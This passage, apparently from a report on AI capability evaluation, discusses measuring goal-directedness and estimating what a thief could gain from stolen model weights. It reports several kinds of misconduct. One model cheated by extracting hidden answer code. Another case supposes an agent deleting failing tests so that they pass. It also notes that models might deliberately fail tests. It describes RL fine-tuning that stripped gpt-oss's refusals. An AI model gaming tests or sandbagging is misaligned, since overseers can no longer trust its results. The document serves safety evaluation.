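One approach is to ask how much easier a system's choices are to predict if one assumes that it is pursuing a goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use the example of a mouse with a piece of cheese on its left or right. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. Someone who assumes that it moves at random gives each direction a probability of 0.5. Someone who assumes that it wants the cheese but makes mistakes can give the right direction a probability of 0.8. The mouse's score is the average improvement in the logarithm of the probability:

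0.8 · ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores ln 2, or 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, while one that moves at random scores 0. The maximum is higher with several choices in a row, because each choice can add evidence of a goal.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any outcome it can't affect. A Predictor whose answers are never used would score zero for every outcome, so the evaluator has to measure the whole system after each step. The score also depends on which outcomes the evaluator considers. A system that always responds the same way to the same input is perfectly goal-directed towards producing its own outputs, which is uninformative. If the evaluator doesn't measure the outcome the system is really pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. Calculating the score requires running different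 policies in the same environment, which is possible in a simulated warehouse but rarely in a real one.

This score doesn't separate effort from skill. A mouse with a poor sense of smell might try hard and still go the wrong way one time in five, while another with a perfect nose might wander off equally often. Both score 0.19. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare a system's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

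GD = (actual − random) / (achievable − random).

Here, "achievable" is the result the system would get if it fully used the skills it shows on separate parts of the task. One task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using measurements with random errors. Suppose that two random blocks make a 15 cm tower on average, and that a model, when it only has to measure blocks, measures them well enough to build a 17 cm tower. If it builds a 16 cm tower in the full task, its goal-directedness is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring skill allows.

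Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and most were not fully goal-directed. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Encouraging one model to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed far below what its abilities allowed. The models' ranking by goal-directedness was similar across tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. But the study used only tasks with blocks, and it tested models available in early 2025, without scaffolds or extended reasoning.

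For a stolen predictor, this score indicates how much capability the evaluator might have missed. If the system completes few tasks but its goal-directedness is close to 1, a thief would have to improve its underlying skills. If the score is 0.4, much of its ability is going unused, and a stricter scaffold or a little RL could raise its success rate with little effort. In that case, the evaluator should treat the measured success rate as an underestimate.

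Neither measure alone shows whether fine-tuning has given the model a goal that nobody assigned. The evaluator can look for one by changing the assigned goal or by adding something irrelevant that the model might still pursue. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the second method with GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The model moved through a grid towards a target, sometimes needing a key to open a door on the way. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs. Of its wrong moves, 75 percent were towards the key.

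The model's attraction to irrelevant keys could be a habit of treating keys as useful rather than a lasting goal. An evaluator could run the same test before and after RL to check whether the attraction to irrelevant objects grew. Arghal and colleagues also recovered a rough map of the grid and some planned moves from the model's internal activity. They recommend combining such methods with behavioural tests, because a system with its own goals might behave well, or deliberately fail a test, to further those goals.

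Some researchers doubt that such a test can be objective. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises both MacDermott's definition and attempts to find goals inside a network. If this criticism is right, a score of 0.6 means little on its own, but an evaluator could still learn something by comparing the scores of two versions of the same system on the same tasks. For reporting, a coarser scale may be enough. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes one that starts with purely reactive systems, followed by systems that can restate a goal but are easy to redirect, and then systems that keep to a goal for a short time.

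### Two earlier tests

METR (2024) measured how much OpenAI's further training of a base model and METR's own scaffolding each contributed to an agent's success. It used 195 fairly easy tasks, such as fixing servers and answering research questions. With a simple scaffold and a demonstration of how an agent behaves, the GPT-4 base model completed 5 percent of them. With the same type of scaffold, the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions completed 30 percent. METR then added better tools and prompts, and a second model that picked the best of eight proposed actions at each step. This raised the success rate to 38 percent, but the increase was not statistically significant.

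The rise from 5 to 30 percent was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR tentatively concluded that a model already well trained as an agent is hard to improve dramatically. A stolen predictor hasn't had that training, so a thief could expect a larger gain.

METR gives reasons why its figures could be too high or too low. It spent only a day or two on prompting the base model, so more work on prompts could probably have raised the score above 5 percent without any training. It could fine-tune the later model only through OpenAI's interface, whereas a thief with the weights would have more options. Question-answering and reasoning tasks counted for about 60 percent of the overall score, so the results only partly measure agency. The study was also too small to tell whether the last eight points were a real gain. Halving the margin of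 error would take about four times as many tasks, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks.

OpenAI ran a test closer to a thief's situation before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, meaning that it would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. OpenAI also asked whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

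Wallace and colleagues first used RL to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and its general abilities remained intact. They then trained it further with RL in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in cybersecurity, on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model no longer refused. On OpenAI's own tests, it beat the closed model o3 only once, by one point. It generally outscored three leading open-weight models, but often only slightly. In cybersecurity, the extra training made no clear difference. Wallace and colleagues also tried training on successful examples and choosing the best of several actions, but neither added more than four percentage points. In simulated computer networks, none of the models succeeded without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded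 that the fine-tuned model had not reached High capability in either field, and the results contributed to the decision to release the weights.

These small gains don't imply that a stolen Predictor would be hard to improve. The gpt-oss models had already undergone extensive RL, and Wallace and colleagues didn't expect dramatic changes from more. METR's result for the GPT-4 base model is the closer precedent for a predictor without such training.

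The cybersecurity failures support the use of harmless tasks. Most came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon, which would also show up when a system repairs a website. But METR points out that dangerous skills may be further from what a developer has already optimised, which would leave more room for easy gains. A harmless test could miss those gains.

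In OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models or give them the same tools, and they acknowledge that this underestimates those models. Attackers could have improved the rivals too, so the comparison probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added. However, small training sets and simple scaffolds may have led the researchers to underestimate gpt-oss.

They also warn against looking only at the difference from existing models. Each release could be slightly better than the last until open models reached a dangerous level, without any single release seeming to add much. A developer therefore also needs an absolute limit.

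### How the test can mislead

The most dangerous error is to convert a predictor badly and conclude that it is hard to convert. In METR's 2024 study, two popular agent programs did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model. Refining a scaffold that already works properly may matter little, as METR found with Claude Code and Codex. An evaluator can check a team's skill by having it convert an open base model whose developer has also released an agent version. If the team's version is much worse than the developer's, the team's result for the stolen predictor is probably too low. Prime Intellect converted GLM-4.5-Air-Base without falling far short of the developer's version.

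A test with only short tasks can hide a large gain in reliability on long tasks, or make a small gain look large. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A planning loop that raises a predictor's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes may have added less ability than a tenfold increase suggests.

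Longer tasks are harder to score, because success often depends on judgement that a program can't check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update from November, that the capabilities they track are also getting harder to measure. METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

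A long horizon on tasks that a program can check may exaggerate what an agent can do on other tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this is already happening, citing data from inside OpenAI and Google that point to much shorter horizons in real work. Comparing the stolen model with free ones reduces the problem, since both sets of results have the same bias. But if the Predictor's main strength is judgement, a test using only checkable tasks would miss much of what the theft adds.

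Cheating can affect the result even more. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored such attempts:

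| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Counting them as failures may underrate the model, which might have solved the task properly if it hadn't found a shortcut.

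An evaluator measuring what a thief could do with a stolen predictor should normally count cheating as failure, since a thief who wants a working website gains nothing from a program that only passes the test. The report should also give the result with cheating counted as success. If the two results would lead to different decisions, the evaluator needs to close the loopholes that allowed the cheating and run the affected tasks again.

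Cheating can also arise without any fine-tuning. Suppose a planning loop gives the highest utility to the statement "the tests pass". An accurate Predictor may forecast that deleting the failing tests will make the statement true, and the loop will then delete them. The forecast is correct, but the program queried the wrong outcome. The evaluator should instead query whether the fault is gone, because a competent thief would make the same correction.

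### An example assessment

Suppose that a developer has trained a Predictor and must decide whether to publish the weights or keep them in secure storage. All the numbers in this example are invented. The assumed thief is one engineer with a coding agent and up to $1 million. Before the test, the developer decides to publish only if both conditions hold:

- The theft raises the best available 50 percent time horizon by less than half at every budget, on every type of task.
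- No system built from the stolen weights has a horizon of more than 40 hours.

The evaluator uses software repairs that a program can check, and plans for a simulated delivery company where each system gets only one attempt. On the software repairs, the stolen and free systems differ by less than 10 percent at every budget. On the delivery plans, the results are:

| Step | Total spent | With the stolen Predictor | With a free base model |
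|---|---|---|---|
| Planning loop | $3,000 | 0.5 hours | 0.2 hours |
| Tools and memory | $8,000 | 1 hour | 0.5 hours |
| Pairing with an open-weight agent | $20,000 | 18 hours | 6 hours |
| Light fine-tuning | $100,000 | 20 hours | 8 hours |
| RL up to the budget | $1,000,000 | 24 hours | 15 hours |

The open-weight agent has a horizon of six hours without any help, so planning loops and tools alone would not make the theft worthwhile. Pairing the agent with the Predictor triples its horizon (confidence interval 1.9 to 4.7 times), while pairing it with the free base model adds nothing. Spending $1 million on free models would still give the thief a less capable planner than the theft provides for $20,000.

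The paired system's goal-directedness is 0.9, so the evaluator probably has not missed much ability that the system left unused. If cheating counts as success, the horizons at this step become 21 and 7 hours, and their ratio is still three. The stolen systems stay below the 40-hour limit, but the theft clearly raises the horizon by more than half, so the developer does not publish the weights.

These results suggest that the developer should focus on preventing anyone from copying the weights. Making the weights harder to fine-tune would do little, because the thief gets 18 of the 24 hours without changing them. The developer also can't rely on the thief lacking money or skill, since one engineer could do the pairing for $20,000. The developer should repeat the pairing test whenever a better open-weight agent comes out.
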